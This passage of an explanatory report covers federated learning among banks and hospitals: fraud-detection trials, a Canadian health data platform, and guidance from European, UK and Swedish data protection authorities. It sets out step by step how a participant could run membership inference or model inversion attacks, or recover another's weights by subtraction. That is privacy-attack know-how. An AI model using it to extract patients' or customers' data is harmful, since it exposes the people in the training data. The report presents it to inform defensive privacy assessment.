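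In a second experiment, the banks themselves added the noise for differential privacy during local training, so the guarantee did not depend on the server. After 100 rounds, the F1 score fell from 0.920 without noise to 0.879 at an $\varepsilon$ of 10 and 0.791 at an $\varepsilon$ of 1. At an $\varepsilon$ of 10, one transaction could still make a given result about 22,000 times as likely, so a meaningful worst-case guarantee would make the model much less accurate.

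Public accounts of such trials need careful reading because they can differ on what data was used. J.P. Morgan writes on its website that each institution trained a model on its own data, whereas Roth and colleagues describe purely synthetic data.

In the earlier AIKYA trial, by contrast, only the banks could start a merge, and each could sit out a round. But the server needed just two banks to proceed, and the trial had only two, so each could have worked out the other's weights by subtraction. Upadhyay and colleagues had assumed trusted participants and used synthetic data, so nothing leaked. They left open who owns the shared model, how members coordinate its versions, and how they resolve conflicts. They also warned that legal and organisational work could grow quickly with the number of members.

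Banks could instead have the server hosted by Swift, the cooperative that carries payment messages between them. Its members own it, so the banks would be trusting a body they jointly control. *Google Cloud and Swift pioneer advanced AI and federated learning tech* (Dave and Santhanagopalan, 2024) describes a plan in which Swift would manage the central server inside a trusted execution environment, with secure aggregation. Rhino Health would supply the federated learning platform, and Capgemini would handle the implementation. Swift would also provide the starting model, so the banks would still have to trust it for that.

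In September 2025, Swift (2025) reported that, in trials with 13 institutions, a model trained on ten million artificial transactions was twice as effective at spotting known frauds as one trained on a single institution's data. Swift plans to follow these with tests on real transactions. So none of these three bank trials has shown how well the arrangements work when members have real money and customer data at stake.

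### A Canadian hospital network

The Digital Health & Discovery Platform, led by the Terry Fox Research Institute in Canada, splits authority between a central hub and the hospitals, as it described in October 2026 in *A health data sharing platform putting federated learning into action*. Each hospital runs its own node. The hub receives only summaries, such as table names, record counts and date ranges, and uses them to show researchers what data exist. The hub also checks who the researchers are and which services they may use. A researcher in Vancouver who wants to study patients in Montreal and Toronto then needs approval from each hospital involved before running any analysis there.

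An attacker who took over the hub could create false researcher accounts, but each hospital would still decide whether to give them access to its data. One hospital's refusal does not stop the others from taking part. However, every hospital runs its own approval process, which slows down studies that need many sites. If the hub goes offline, new researchers presumably cannot log in, so it remains a single point of failure for access.

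The platform's developers acknowledge that even summaries and models can reveal sensitive information, and they are still testing the privacy protections with partners. For example, a count of three patients with a rare disease at a small hospital might be enough to identify them. The ten hospitals could avoid this by reporting every count below ten as "fewer than ten".

### What data protection authorities expect

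In June 2025 the EDPS and Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, published the briefing *Federated Learning*. They see real advantages in the approach, because data stay under the control of the organisation that collected them and there is no central store for thieves to copy. But they want the controllers to examine, case by case and at the start of a project, whether updates or the finished model contain personal data. They also want every participant's machines, the connections and the server protected, because attackers will look for the least protected part. The briefing is a technical description and does not set EDPS policy, so the hospitals cannot treat it as a ruling.

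Some of the EDPS and AEPD's advice on federated learning is hard to combine. They recommend looking for outliers among participants' updates to detect poisoning, but also recommend secure aggregation, which hides the individual updates. They suggest that the server collect statistics about each participant's data to judge its quality, but these statistics can also be sensitive. A hospital's lawyers and engineers should decide together which advice takes priority.

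UK guidance is similar. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024) advises organisations to assess whether an attacker could observe individual updates, follow changes in the model over time, or manipulate it. If the assessment shows that the exchanged information could identify people, organisations should combine federated learning with other privacy technologies.

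The most instructive case is Swedish. Region Halland and Sahlgrenska University Hospital wanted to train a model that predicts which heart failure patients will return to hospital within 30 days. They asked the Swedish data protection authority, IMY, for guidance before using real patient data. In IMY's *Federerad maskininlärning mellan två vårdgivare* (2023), the authority answered three questions:

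1. May each provider train the model on its own patients? Apparently yes, because IMY reads the law's provisions on improving the quality of care as open to new technology.
2. Does the exchange of model weights disclose patient data to the other provider? IMY concluded that it can, in this project.
3. Is there a legal basis for that disclosure? IMY did not find one. Swedish patient data are generally secret, and it did not examine whether an exception applied.

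The second answer relied on two attacks that a provider could carry out with the finished model and its own patient records. In a membership inference attack, the provider runs the shared model on real patients from its own training data and on invented ones, and uses the outputs to train a second model to tell the two groups apart. It then runs other possible patients through both models. Any patient classified as part of the training data who is not the provider's own probably belongs to the other provider. In a model inversion attack, the provider adjusts an invented patient until the shared model makes its prediction with near certainty, which suggests that a similar patient was in the training data.

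The providers estimated that either attack would take specialist knowledge, deliberate intent and a couple of weeks' work, and might still fail. IMY considered the possibility of an attack sufficient for its conclusion, but stressed that the conclusion does not apply to every form of federated learning. Because this project had only two members, either could also have used subtraction to get the other's weights. In a group of ten hospitals, no single hospital could do this. The ten would still need differential privacy to limit the two attacks that IMY described, because those attacks use the finished model.

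Valadi and colleagues say the review led the providers not to extend the project. They attribute IMY's concern to gradient inversion, although IMY's report describes the other two attacks. Most of the researchers work for Scaleout Systems, a Swedish company that makes federated learning software, so they have a stake in the question. They argue that regulators and hospitals need better evidence about which attacks work in practice, since both excessive fear and false reassurance are harmful.

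They also report that Swedish authorities now more often describe federated learning and similar technologies as a way to share data responsibly, provided that someone has assessed the specific risks. Some legal questions remain open. *A sandbox study proposal for private and distributed health data analysis* (2025) calls for guidelines on secure aggregation, because hospitals may have to treat masked or encrypted partial results as personal data in their own right. IMY's 2023 review also did not settle whether the two providers were jointly responsible for the central server.

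The ten hospitals could follow the Swedish providers' example and approach their regulator with made-up data before training on real patient data. They should bring the results of membership inference tests on their model and a plan naming who is responsible for the server.
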